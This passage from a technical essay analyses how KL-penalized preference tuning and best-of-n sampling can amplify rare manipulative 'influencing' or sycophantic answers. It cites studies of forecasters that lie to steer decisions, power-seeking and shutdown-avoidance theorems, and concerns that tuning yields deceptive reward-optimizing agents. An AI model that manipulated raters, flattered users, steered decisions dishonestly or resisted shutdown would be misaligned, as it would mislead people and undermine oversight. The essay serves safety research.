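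PPO with a fixed reward model resembles the ordinary learners, since each update uses only the current score. But developers also choose among checkpoints, training settings and whole models. If they choose by user ratings or return visits, they can select for effects on users that no single update rewarded. Developers compare far fewer candidates than the 1,000 learners in Krueger and colleagues' largest populations, so this selection pressure is probably weaker, but it comes from outside the objective that the KL penalty restrains.

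### Forecasters that steer the decision

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives an example where optimizing a forecast harder makes it more harmful. An intensive care unit gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70 percent. For one type of patient, the risk is 90 percent without extra care and 20 percent with it. Gradient descent that ignores the prediction's effect never settles, because a prediction above 70 percent brings extra care and fewer deaths, which pushes the prediction down until the care stops and deaths rise again. An optimal predictor predicts exactly 70 percent. The patients then get no extra care and 90 percent of them die, but the prediction is off by only 20 points, while any prediction high enough to get them care would be off by more than 50.

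In Hudson's experiments, a forecaster predicts what would happen under each available action, and a decision-maker uses the predictions to choose one. Suppose action 1 has a 50 percent chance of success and action 2 has a 25 percent chance. An honest forecaster leads the decision-maker to choose action 1 and gets an average logarithmic score of −0.693. If the forecaster falsely gives action 1 a 20 percent chance, the decision-maker chooses action 2. The forecaster's average score improves to −0.562 because action 2's outcome is more predictable.

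Hudson removes this benefit by having two forecasters compete and subtracting each one's score from the other's. If both are accurate about action 2, neither gains by steering the decision toward it. Lying also becomes risky. Suppose one forecaster lies, the other is honest, and the decision-maker goes by the more favorable forecast for each action. The decision-maker then chooses action 1, and the liar scores −0.916 to the honest forecaster's −0.693, for a net loss of 0.223.

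To test this, Hudson trained small models in an artificial environment with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight context variables. A randomly initialized network set the true probabilities, and a decision-maker with random preferences favored actions with better predicted results. Hudson deliberately computed the gradient through each prediction's effect on the decision, so training could directly reinforce steering.

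Without competition, the models became the most accurate about whichever action the decision-maker chose, because they steered the decision-maker toward predictable actions. Their accuracy across all actions rose at first and then dropped sharply, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. Under the zero-sum objective, accuracy across all actions kept rising and the decision-maker did better.

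In a second experiment, Hudson started with models that had already learned to steer. Removing the gradient through the decision reduced the steering, but competition between two slightly different predictions from the same model reduced it faster and further. A model can therefore keep a disposition, at least for a while, after the incentive that produced it is removed.

Hudson chose a training method that would teach the model to act on the incentive, so the experiments don't show how often ordinary training would do so. Hudson also lists other ways a model could learn to steer. It might search for the prediction with the highest expected score, generalize badly from historical data, or come from a training process that doesn't use gradients. Developers might also select among models, as in population-based training.

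### Theorems that drop optimality

Another response to the optimal-policy assumption is to prove similar conclusions without it. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) uses optimal policies as a formal model of highly intelligent agents and defines power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. In many environments, optimal policies for most reward functions keep options open and avoid shutdown. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces optimality with retargetability, which roughly means that changing the reward can redirect the system's choice from one set of outcomes to another.

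In their introductory example, Pac-Man can die immediately or survive to reach a cherry or an apple. If the three outcomes have utilities 10, 5 and 0 in some order, a maximizer survives under four of the six possible assignments. Swapping death's utility with the cherry's or the apple's turns any assignment that makes death best into one that makes survival best. More generally, if every reward function that favors set A has n distinct rearrangements that favor set B, and no two of these functions share a rearrangement, then at least n times as many functions favor B as favor A.

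This counting argument also applies to systems that don't maximize utility. Turner and Tadepalli prove that the same tendency holds for systems that minimize utility, accept any outcome whose utility is above a threshold, or draw k options at random and take the best. It also holds for Boltzmann choice, where the probability of each outcome is proportional to exp(utility / T) and a higher T makes the choice more random.

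Boltzmann choice looks much like KL-penalized tuning, whose exact solution gives each answer a probability proportional to π_ref × exp(reward / β). The difference is the reference model. Turner and Tadepalli's versions of Boltzmann choice and best-of-k start from equal weight on every option, while a pretrained model starts with very unequal probabilities. Take one plain answer and two influencing answers, again with rewards 10, 5 and 0 in some order. The table counts the assignments for which the tuned policy gives an influencing answer more often than the plain one:

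| β | All three answers start equally likely | Plain answer starts at 99.98%, the others at 0.01% each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| 1 | 4 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| 0.5 | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 |

With a strong penalty, influencing answers are not the more common choice under any rearrangement of these rewards. As the penalty weakens, the result for equal starting probabilities holds again.

Turner and Tadepalli recognize that weak learners may not be retargetable. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the algorithm DQN explores too poorly to leave the first room, so rewarding it for items in other rooms can't get it to go there. Go-Explore explores far better and probably can be redirected this way. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more impressive algorithms will generally be more retargetable. Also, "most reward functions" refers to a count of possible functions, and developers don't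 choose theirs at random.

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) ask what follows if training gives an agent a goal that differs from the training reward. They consider every goal that would make the agent's behavior in training optimal. For instance, an agent that always found a coin at the end of a game level could have learned to seek the coin or the end of the level. They then put the agent in a new situation where it can shut down or continue.

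If shutdown is best under some goal, swapping its reward with that of a state the agent can revisit indefinitely makes continuing best, because the agent can collect the large reward repeatedly. The new goal still fits the training data, which contain neither state. With n such states, n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals favor avoiding shutdown, or 90 percent if n is 9. This argument drops the assumption that the agent maximizes its training reward, but still requires the agent to act optimally for whatever goal it learned.

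A preference-tuned assistant meets few of the assumptions that replace optimality in these two papers:

| Assumption | Does a preference-tuned assistant meet it? |
|---|---|
| Changing the reward can redirect the choice | Partly, for answers that the reference model gives often enough and when β is low enough |
| The system chooses among final outcomes | Not when the score depends only on the text |
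| Training gives the model a goal | Unknown |
| The goal is a random draw from those that fit the training data | Unlikely, since pretraining and the KL penalty both favor some behaviors over others |
| The agent gives later rewards nearly full weight | Standard RLHF does not train this, because the episode ends with the answer |
| The new situation leads to no state seen in training | Rarely, since most conversations resemble training prompts |

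Long agentic tasks fit better, because the model takes many actions and the score can depend on the state it leaves behind. Even there, *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) cautions that in many situations no option clearly gives more power than another, so a general tendency to seek power predicts little about which option an agent will choose. The tendency is more predictive when an agent has a chance to gain absolute or nearly absolute power.

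## What KL-penalized tuning aims at

If training worked perfectly, KL-penalized tuning would produce the policy given by π_ref × exp(reward / β), the formula behind the comparison with Boltzmann choice. It is called the tilted policy because it tilts the reference distribution toward high reward. For a preference-tuned assistant, this policy replaces the reward maximizer in arguments about oracles. Like the reward maximizer, it is an idealization, but it depends on the reference model and β as well as the reward.

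### Deriving the tilted policy

Fix a prompt and write π(y) for the probability of answer y. Training looks for the probabilities that maximize

sum over y of π(y) × r(y) − β × sum over y of π(y) × ln( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

while still adding up to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) solves this with a Lagrange multiplier, a standard tool for such constraints. The idea is that at the best policy, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't help, so an extra bit of probability must be worth the same wherever it goes. Differentiating the objective with respect to π(y) gives that worth:

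r(y) − β × ( ln( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) + 1 ) = the same constant for every y

Rearranging, ln π(y) equals ln π_ref(y) + r(y) / β plus a constant. Taking exponentials gives the tilted policy:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp( r(y) / β ) / Z

Z is the average of exp(r / β) over the reference model's answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Adding 100 to every reward leaves the probabilities unchanged, as in the Bradley-Terry formula. Multiplying every reward by 10 has the same effect as dividing β by 10, so a value of β means little without the scale of the rewards.

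Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, shows how much worse any other policy does. The objective for a policy q equals

β × ( ln Z − KL(q ‖ π*) )

The tilted policy is therefore the only optimum, and every other policy scores lower on the objective by β times its KL divergence from the tilted policy. In the earlier medical example with β = 0.5, the tilted policy gives the better answer 88 percent of the time and scores 0.717, while a policy that always gives that answer scores 0.653.

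### Between the reference model and the maximizer

Comparing two answers removes Z from the formula:

tuned odds of a over b = reference odds of a over b × exp( (r(a) − r(b)) / β )

As β grows, the exponential approaches 1 and the policy approaches the reference model. As β falls toward zero, the exponential grows without limit whenever a scores higher than b. Probability then concentrates on the highest-scoring answers that the reference model can give, as Zhao notes. If several answers tie for the top score, they keep the relative frequencies they had in the reference model. This limit is the maximizer that the oracle arguments assume, if the reference model can give the top-scoring answer. At any β above zero, every answer the reference model can give keeps some probability.

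Suppose the reference model gives an influencing answer 1 percent of the time and an honest answer otherwise, and the influencing answer scores 2 points higher. Under the Bradley-Terry model, raters would prefer the influencing answer in 88 percent of comparisons.

| β | Multiplier on the odds | Probability of the influencing answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.22 | 1.2% |
| 1 | 7.39 | 7% |
| 0.5 | 54.6 | 36% |
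| 0.25 | 2,981 | 97% |
| 0.1 | 485 million | over 99.999% |

A maximizer would give the influencing answer every time in every row. The tilted policy rarely gives it when β is 1 but nearly always does when β is 0.25, because halving β squares the multiplier. If we know only that an assistant's tuning was limited, we can't tell which row describes it.

The value of β means little without information about the reference model. Dymetman considers a reward of 1 for answers that pass a check and 0 for the rest. For 90 percent of answers to pass, β must be about 0.23 if 10 percent of the reference model's answers pass, and about 0.45 if half of them do.

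### Tuning as Bayesian updating

In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret the tilted policy as the result of applying Bayes' rule. The rule multiplies the prior probability of each possibility by how well it fits the evidence, then rescales. The reference model is the prior, exp(r / β) measures the fit to the evidence, and the tilted policy is the posterior, or updated distribution.

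They use this reading to explain the penalty's purpose. Without the penalty, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring text, or on several if they tie. This "distribution collapse" would occur even if training explored every possible text and the reward captured human preferences exactly. With the penalty, training aims at a distribution spread over many texts, which they think explains why tuned models keep much of the original model's fluency and variety.

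On this reading, β sets the strength of the evidence. Halving β is like seeing the same evidence twice, since exp(r / 0.5) = exp(r) × exp(r). Evidence can also accumulate over several rounds of tuning. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that if developers reach the optimum k times, each time making the latest policy the new reference model, they end up with the tilted policy for β / k. At β = 1, one round would take the influencing answer from 1 percent to 7 percent, and four rounds would take it to 97 percent. In the paper's experiments, resetting the reference model matched a lower β on proxy reward but achieved significantly more gold reward. The formula doesn't explain that difference, so the route training takes also affects the result.

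The target of KL-penalized tuning is a posterior with the reference model as its prior, so it inherits the reference model's faults. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, point out that this happens even with a perfect reward model. Suppose people prefer apples to oranges 70 percent of the time, and the reference model recommends apples 90 percent of the time. At β = 1, perfect tuning makes the model recommend apples 95 percent of the time, which is further from people's preferences. Stopping training early can't fully remove the bias, because the target itself is biased.

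Their remedy replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for variety, which makes the ideal policy match the preferences in the reward model. In the influence example, however, a policy that matched the raters would give the influencing answer 88 percent of the time instead of 7 percent. The KL penalty preserves the reference model's habits, which is a drawback if the raters judge well but offers some protection if answers can fool them.

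### Tuning as conditioning a predictor

In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) treat a pretrained model as a predictor of the world as seen through its training data. They compare the process that collected the data to a camera, because the model predicts what that process would pick up. A prompt conditions the prediction, so the model predicts what would come next if the prompt's text had appeared. They suggest that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty can also condition the predictor. Their "RLHF conditioning hypothesis" is that RLHF produces a predictor restricted by some condition rather than something like an agent.

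The tilted policy that tuning targets is the reference model conditioned on passing a random filter. The filter keeps each answer drawn from the reference model with probability exp((r − r_max) / β), where r is the answer's reward and r_max is the highest reward. Sampling repeats until an answer passes, and the answers that pass follow the tilted policy. In the influence example with β = 0.5, 10,000 draws contain about 100 influencing answers, which all pass. About 181 of the 9,900 honest answers also pass, so 36 percent of the answers that pass are influencing.

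If the hypothesis is right, tuning makes the model choose more often from the influencing answers its predictions already contained. It doesn't give the model a goal of finding new ways to influence people. Hubinger and colleagues call the hypothesis plausible but uncertain. They worry that tuning could instead produce an agent that optimizes for high reward, possibly by deception. To predict people well, a model probably needs some machinery for predicting how they plan. Tuning for helpfulness might first make the model predict a very helpful agent, then discard everything except that agent's optimization process.

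If the model is a predictor, developers could look for a safe condition and choose a reward that selects it, but if it is an agent, they would have no reason to expect a change of condition to stop it from pursuing its objective. The formula is consistent with both cases because it specifies only how often a model gives each answer, not how the model computes it.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes a related view, in which a model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and post-training elicits and refines one of them, the Assistant. Refining a character allows for more change than conditioning does. If the reference model were just a mixture of characters, tilting would multiply each character's share by the average of exp(r / β) over that character's answers, divided by Z. Characters who flatter the rater would gain share relative to candid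 ones if their average were higher.

### When training misses the target

The Bayesian and conditioning readings describe the target, which training only approximates. Korbak and colleagues list two ways to fail. The target may misrepresent what people want, or training may not reach it. Dymetman divides the second failure into two cases. The network may be unable to represent the target, or gradient training may not find it even if the network can represent it.

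Dymetman's small example has 27 possible three-token sequences, and the nine whose first and last tokens match earn a reward. In the tuned model, the last token depends only on the middle one, so the model can't match it to the first directly. At β = 0.2, the model put 97 percent of its probability on the three sequences that repeat one token throughout. At β = 0.1, it put 97 percent on just one of them. The ideal policy for β near zero would spread its probability over all nine rewarded sequences, with about 49 percent on the six to which the tuned model gave almost none.

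A model that could represent the target also collapsed when training started from the reference model with a small β, but starting from a solution for a moderate β substantially reduced the collapse. In large language models, most KL penalties as developers implement them also give biased gradients of the objective they are supposed to optimize, according to *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025).

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) approximates the tilted policy without training, by drawing 8,192 answers to each prompt from the reference model and reweighting them by exp(r / β). Like best-of-n sampling, this method usually misses very rare answers.

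### Which behaviors become more common

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use the tilted policy to work out how tuning changes any behavior. Let g(y) measure the behavior, for instance as 1 if an answer is influencing and 0 if it isn't. Tilting multiplies the probability of each answer by a weight w(y) = exp(r(y) / β) / Z, and these weights average 1 over the reference model's answers. The change in the behavior is therefore

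average of g × w − (average of g) × (average of w) = Cov(g, w)

with every average taken under the reference model. The covariance is positive if answers that show the behavior tend to get larger weights. In principle, then, someone who has the reference model and the reward model can predict the direction of change before any tuning takes place.

For a behavior that is either present or absent, with reference probability p, the result becomes

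change = p × (1 − p) × (M_present − M_absent) / Z

where each M is the average of exp(r / β) over answers with or without the behavior. In the 1 percent example at β = 1, setting the honest reward to 0, this gives 0.01 × 0.99 × (7.39 − 1) / 1.064 = 0.059. That is the rise from 1 percent to 7 percent. Because of the factor p × (1 − p), a moderate β has little effect on a behavior that the reference model almost never or almost always shows.

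Under weak pressure, exp(r / β) is close to 1 + r / β, and the formula simplifies to

change ≈ (1 / β) × p × (1 − p) × (average reward with the behavior − average reward without it)

Shapira and colleagues prove that if the covariance between a behavior and reward is positive on average over prompts, all sufficiently weak tuning makes the behavior more common. So if influencing answers score higher on average, even very weak tuning makes them more common, although the change may be small. In their experiments with sycophancy, the reward gap predicted the direction of change.

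This test differs from the third premise of the oracle argument, which concerns whether some influencing answer scores higher than every honest one. Suppose that answers agreeing with a user's mistake all score 1, while corrections score 0 except for an excellent 1 percent that score 5. A maximizer would correct the user. Weak tuning makes agreement more common, because agreeing answers average 1 and corrections average 0.05. Agreement becomes rarer than in the reference model only when 1/β passes about 1.04 and the excellent corrections gain enough weight. Tuning can therefore make influencing answers more common even when the highest-scoring answer is honest.

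Best-of-n sampling follows a similar rule. If U(y) is the share of the reference model's answers that score no higher than y, the average of a behavior g changes by n × Cov(g, U^(n−1)), again under the reference model. Only the ranking of the answers matters, not the size of the reward differences. This result is exact for the real procedure if the best answer in each sample is unique, while the result for tuning describes an ideal that training approximates.

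The average reward gap between influencing and honest answers depends on the raters' choices. If the Bradley-Terry model fits those choices exactly, the gap equals the average log odds that raters prefer an influencing answer to an honest one. This average can be negative even when influencing answers win most comparisons. Suppose 95 percent of influencing answers win 60 percent of their comparisons with honest answers, and the other 5 percent are so transparent that they win one time in 10,000. Influencing answers win 57 percent of comparisons overall, but their average log odds are −0.08, so weak tuning makes them rarer.

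Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest correction that stops a behavior from increasing. When β × ln(M_present / M_absent) is positive, developers would subtract it from the reward of every answer that shows the behavior. In the 1 percent example, the correction is 2 points, which cancels the whole advantage. This method requires a reliable detector of influence, and training might favor answers that exploit the detector's mistakes.

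### Influence that falls and then rises

The opposite can also happen. Suppose 10 percent of the reference model's answers are influencing and the rest are honest. Honest answers score 1. Of the influencing answers, 99 percent fail to sway the rater and score −1, while 1 percent succeed and score 5. A maximizer would always give one of the successful answers, but the average influencing answer scores −0.94.

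| 1/β | Influencing answers | Successful influencing answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (reference model) | 10% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 4.6% | 0.8% |
| 1 | 7.0% | 5.6% |
| 1.12 | 10% | 9% |
| 1.25 | 14.8% | 14.0% |
| 2 | 76.8% | 76.8% |

When 1/β is small, tilting favors the kind of answer with the higher average reward, so influence declines at first. It reaches its lowest level, 4.3 percent, when 1/β is about 0.65, then rises and exceeds its 10 percent share in the reference model once 1/β passes about 1.12. By 1/β = 2, tilting has multiplied the odds of a successful influencing answer over an honest one by 2,981, which more than makes up for its rarity. The values 0.65 and 1.12 do not depend on the 10 percent starting share.

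At 1/β = 0.5, tuning would have more than halved the number of influencing answers, but the successful ones would already be eight times as common as before. The total falls because the failed attempts disappear first, so a developer who tracked only the total might expect further tuning to help.

The point of reversal depends on how well the successful answers score. If they scored 3 instead of 5, influence would stay below its starting level until 1/β reached about 2.3. In best-of-n sampling, the reversal comes at the same n for any successful score above 1. Influence falls to 0.4 percent at n = 3, returns to 10 percent at about n = 106 and reaches 63 percent at n = 1,000.

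A developer could in principle use the formula to predict the reversal, but only if the data include the rare successful influencing answers. A sample of 100 answers from this reference model has about a 90 percent chance of containing none, in which case tuning would appear to reduce influence at every β.

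## How far a limited budget can move a pretrained model

A developer who draws 100 answers will probably miss one that the reference model gives once in a thousand. Training is limited in the same way, because it can only reinforce answers the model produces. Whether tuning makes an influencing answer common therefore depends on how often the model already gives such answers and how well they score.

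### Effective support

The support of a distribution is the set of outcomes with a probability above zero. If a tuned policy can give an answer outside the reference model's support, its KL divergence from that model is infinite and exceeds any finite budget. In practice this rule excludes almost nothing, because a language model assigns some probability to every token in its vocabulary at every step. Dymetman therefore treats the base model as giving every string a positive probability, including manipulations nobody has thought of yet and every possible page of random letters.

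A more useful boundary is the effective support, the answers that the reference model gives often enough for tuning to find and amplify them. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) defines it for complete solutions to a problem, by whether a feasible number of samples would include one. The boundary depends on the budget and the sampling settings, and an answer that never appears in the samples may still have a nonzero probability.

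The probability here is the probability of a kind of answer. For example, one answer in 20 might flatter the user, even though any particular 500-word text is extremely unlikely.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes one set of experiments that drew 8 answers to each of 128 prompts at every training step, or 1,024 answers per step. At that rate, flattery with a probability of one in 20 would appear about 51 times per step, while a kind of answer with a probability of one in a million would appear about once in 1,000 steps. InstructGPT's reinforcement learning used about 31,000 prompts, and drawing one answer to each would have had about a 3 percent chance of producing any one-in-a-million answer.

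*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, notes that ordinary training on a model's own samples can't extend its exact support, meaning the set of answers to which it gives nonzero probability. The survey adds that finite sampling can narrow the set of answers that appear during training.

### The price of making a rare answer common

Suppose that influencing answers have a total probability p under the reference model and tuning raises it to q. The cheapest way to do this is to multiply the probability of every influencing answer by q/p and that of every other answer by (1 − q)/(1 − p). Favoring some influencing answers over others would add to the divergence without raising q. The ratio inside the KL formula then takes only two values, which gives

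minimum KL = q × ln(q/p) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

Dymetman derives the same expression for rewards of 0 and 1. As q approaches 1, the cost approaches −ln p and never exceeds it.

| Starting probability | Nats to reach 10% | Nats to reach 50% | Nats to reach 90% | Nats to reach near certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.14 | 1.6 | 3.8 | 4.6 |
| 1 in a million | 1.1 | 6.2 | 12.1 | 13.8 |
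| 1 in a trillion | 2.4 | 13.1 | 24.5 | 27.6 |

The KL divergence needed to reach a given probability grows slowly with rarity. In the last two rows, an answer that starts a million times rarer needs only about twice as much. With 1 nat, a policy could raise a one-in-a-million answer to 9.5 percent, or a one-in-a-trillion answer to about 4 percent. A KL budget therefore does little to prevent any single rare behavior if the whole budget goes toward it. Usually much of the budget goes toward tone, length and format, so the formula gives an upper limit on q, not a prediction of it.

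Penalized tuning fixes the penalty per nat of divergence from the pretrained model but doesn't limit the total divergence. In the tilted policy, raising the influencing answer's probability from one in a million to one half takes a reward advantage of 13.8 × β. At β = 1, Bradley-Terry raters with that advantage built into their preferences would reject the answer only about once in a million comparisons. If, more realistically, they prefer it 99 percent of the time, its advantage is ln 99, or about 4.6. The tilted policy then gives it about once in 10,000 answers at β = 1, 1 percent of the time at β = 1/2, and 49 percent at β = 1/3.

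The penalty is also averaged over prompts, so a model that moves 10 nats on 1 percent of prompts and not at all on the rest has an average divergence of 0.1 nats. On those prompts, 10 nats would be enough to raise an answer's probability from one in a million to 76 percent. Resetting the reference model to the current model partway through training returns the measured divergence to zero.

Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *CARE-RFT*, argue that the KL penalty blocks novel answers because it grows without bound as the reference model's probability for a token approaches zero. That growth is only logarithmic. Always choosing a token to which the reference model gives a probability of one in a million adds 13.8 nats to the KL divergence at that position. At β = 0.001, a weight that Yue and colleagues tried, the resulting penalty in the exact objective is less than 0.014, compared with a reward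 of 1 for a correct answer.

At the weight Li and colleagues used, the penalty limited the gains from training. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on reasoning problems, and its accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems rose from 41 percent to 61 percent without the penalty but only to 51 percent with it. The penalty also largely preserved the model's score on TruthfulQA, a test of factual answers, which fell from about 49 percent to 35 percent without the penalty and to 48 percent with it.

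### Capping the ratio

Developers could instead cap the factor by which tuning can raise any answer's probability. If the cap is 1,000, an answer that starts with a one-in-a-million probability can't exceed one in 1,000, however high its reward.

Best-of-n sampling imposes a cap of this kind. It can return an influencing answer only if at least one of the n samples is influencing, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. This is never more than n × p. Its KL divergence from the reference model is at most

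ln n − (n − 1)/n

or about 5.9 nats for n = 1,000.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that this formula, which many papers treat as exact, is only an upper bound. With two equally likely answers, the true divergence can't exceed ln 2 (0.69 nats), but the formula's value keeps growing with n. The formula is accurate when n samples rarely include the same answer twice, as with long texts. If no single answer has a probability above one in a billion, the paper's bound limits the error at n = 1,000 to 0.002 nats.

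Best-of-1,000 uses about 5.9 nats and raises the probability of a one-in-a-million answer to about 0.1 percent. A policy that used the same 5.9 nats entirely to favor that answer would give it 48 percent of the time. Best-of-1,000 favors roughly the top 0.1 percent of all answers, whatever they contain, so the influencing answer gets only its share of the increase. Best-of-n would need an n of about 693,000 to return it half the time.

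Other divergences can distinguish these two policies. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives best-of-n bounds for the Rényi divergences, a family that can weight large probability ratios more heavily than KL does. The most extreme member of the family is the logarithm of the largest ratio. It is at most 6.9 for best-of-1,000 and about 13.1 for the policy that reaches 48 percent.

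The cap exists because best-of-n uses only the ranking of the answers. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) shows that best-of-n is essentially the policy RLHF would learn from a transformed reward. When ties are negligible, an answer's weight is n × U^(n−1), where U is again the share of reference answers that score no higher, so the weight can't exceed n.

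A bounded reward also caps the ratio in penalized tuning, though less reliably. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no answer can become more than exp(1/β) times as likely. At β = 0.1 the cap is about 22,000, so a one-in-a-million answer could reach a probability of about 2 percent. At β = 0.05 the cap is about 485 million, which is too high to limit that answer's probability.

Instead of drawing n answers for every question, developers can train a model to reproduce the best-of-n distribution, as *BOND* (2024) proposes. The trained model only approximates that distribution, so it isn't guaranteed to stay within the cap.

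### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor used a ratio cap to design a safer kind of agent, called a quantilizer. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, summarizes the proposal. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution over actions, such as the actions a human would be likely to take. It ranks them by expected utility and picks at random from the top of the ranking. A 0.01-quantilizer picks from the top 1 percent.

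The quantilizer makes every action in that top 1 percent 100 times as likely and never chooses the others. Suppose actions also have nonnegative costs that the utility function misses. The quantilizer's expected cost is 100 times the top 1 percent's contribution to the base distribution's expected cost, so it is at most 100 times the base distribution's total expected cost. This bound holds even if nobody knows which actions are harmful. Taylor also shows that quantilizers are optimal among strategies with this kind of guarantee.

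A KL limit gives much weaker protection than quantilization. Suppose the base distribution has a one-in-a-million chance of taking an action with a hidden cost of a million, so the expected cost is 1. A 0.001-quantilizer has a KL divergence of 6.9 nats from the base distribution and an expected cost of at most 1,000. Another policy with the same divergence could take the harmful action 55 percent of the time, which would raise the expected cost to about 550,000.

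*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to picking at random from a large heap of apples with one rotten one. The pick is probably safe even though nobody has inspected every apple, whereas optimizing as hard as possible might select only bad ones. The essay also asks where a trusted distribution would come from, which is a serious question for language models because they have learned from flawed human text.

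Even with a good base distribution, the guarantee weakens with repetition. If each answer has a one-in-1,000 chance of being harmful, 1,000 answers will contain one harmful answer on average. If a plan has ten steps and the probability of each can rise at most a thousandfold, the probability of the whole plan could rise by a factor of up to 10³⁰. Taylor shows that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games and in settings where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

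The cap also limits how often rare good answers appear. If the reference model finds a correct proof once in a million attempts, a 0.001-quantilizer finds it at most once in 1,000 attempts. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) considers limited optimization as a defense against reward hacking, on the idea that bad behavior takes more optimization pressure to discover than good behavior. It rejects the method as unlikely to be worthwhile, because it would restrict all of an agent's planning and execution.

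### Measuring reach by repeated sampling

Experiments on reasoning give the best measurements of how far tuning moves a model beyond what it could already do. They mostly use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards on mathematics and code, so they don't test influence on people, but they show how often the starting model already gave the kinds of answers that training made common.

The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while a large k also counts problems that the model solves only occasionally. If training only selects among answers the starting model can already produce, that model's pass@k should catch up with the trained model's as k grows.

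Yue and colleagues found that trained models solved more problems than their base models with one attempt per problem (k = 1), but the base models solved more when k was large. This held across several model families and in mathematics, code and visual reasoning. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 percentage points ahead at k = 128. In another experiment, training raised pass@1 on the training problems from 26.1 to 42.5 percent, while pass@256 fell. The base model could solve nearly all the problems that a trained model could solve.

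Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning for the 25 hardest grade-school problems it had solved and found at least one sound chain of reasoning for 24 of them. They also found that the base model assigned relatively high probability to the trained model's solutions, though they checked this on only two problems.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a similar result on a smaller scale. On 29 problems, a base model's most likely answer was wrong and the trained model's was right. The base model solved 23.5 percent of these problems on a single random attempt and all 29 within 64 attempts. Raising an answer's probability from 23.5 percent to near certainty takes only about 1.4 nats.

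Pass@k is an imperfect measure of what a model's base distribution contains. Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026) note in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* that a gain at large k doesn't prove that a model has found strategies outside that distribution. Failure at large k doesn't prove that a strategy is absent from it either, since a model that fails 1,024 times in a row could still have a success rate as high as 0.3 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. Raising an answer's probability from even 0.1 percent to near certainty would take 6.9 nats, half as much as starting from one in a million.

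### Training that reaches further

In other experiments, reinforcement learning produced gains that repeated sampling from the pretrained model didn't match. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) uses a small artificial task that limits solutions to 256 tokens. As problems get harder, the ordinary method of solving them exceeds that limit more often. The pretrained model almost never completed a solution to the hardest problems, even with 1,024 attempts, but after reinforcement learning it solved them reliably within 16.

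*Ring-Zero* (2026) found that a trillion-parameter model's pass@1024 rose early in training and then leveled off, while its pass@1 kept climbing. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* attributes most of the early improvement to better formatting, but another 2,000 steps after an apparent plateau raised accuracy from 30.0 to 40.8 percent, which the paper considers a modest real gain in reasoning.

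Evidence from models' internal features is harder to interpret. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 features linked to reasoning that were inactive at early checkpoints and active by the end of training. This suggests that training creates new internal mechanisms, but it doesn't show how often the original model could have given the same answers by other means.

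Qu explains some of the disagreement by distinguishing the ability to solve a whole task from the ability to do each step. A model may be able to do every step but almost never combine them. In Qu's experiments on three small models, some checkpoints did each step reliably but did not improve under reinforcement learning, because they never sampled a complete solution. With a modest number of worked examples showing how to combine the steps, they produced some complete solutions, and reinforcement learning then brought large gains.

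Suppose an answer depends on three unusual choices, each with a probability of 1 percent, so the complete answer has a probability of one in a million. If only the complete answer is rewarded, it will take about a million samples to get one reward. If each choice is rewarded separately, training can make all three common, because each appears in about one in 100 samples. The complete answer then becomes likely without first having to appear by chance. Its starting probability and the KL divergence from the pretrained model needed to make it likely are the same in both cases.

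Developers can also supply the missing answers. Yue and colleagues found that distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's solutions, raised pass@k well above the base model's at every k they tested. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) used a teacher's guidance only on problems near or beyond the model's limit, then applied reinforcement learning, and improved both pass@1 and pass@256. Distillation and reinforcement learning are both common in current training, so the final assistant may be able to solve a wider range of problems than the original pretrained model.

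*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) objects to crediting reinforcement learning itself with new abilities. It distinguishes reweighting behavior the model can already reach but rarely produces from combining rewards with search, interaction or new information to change how the model generates answers. Sampling limits apply most directly to reweighting.

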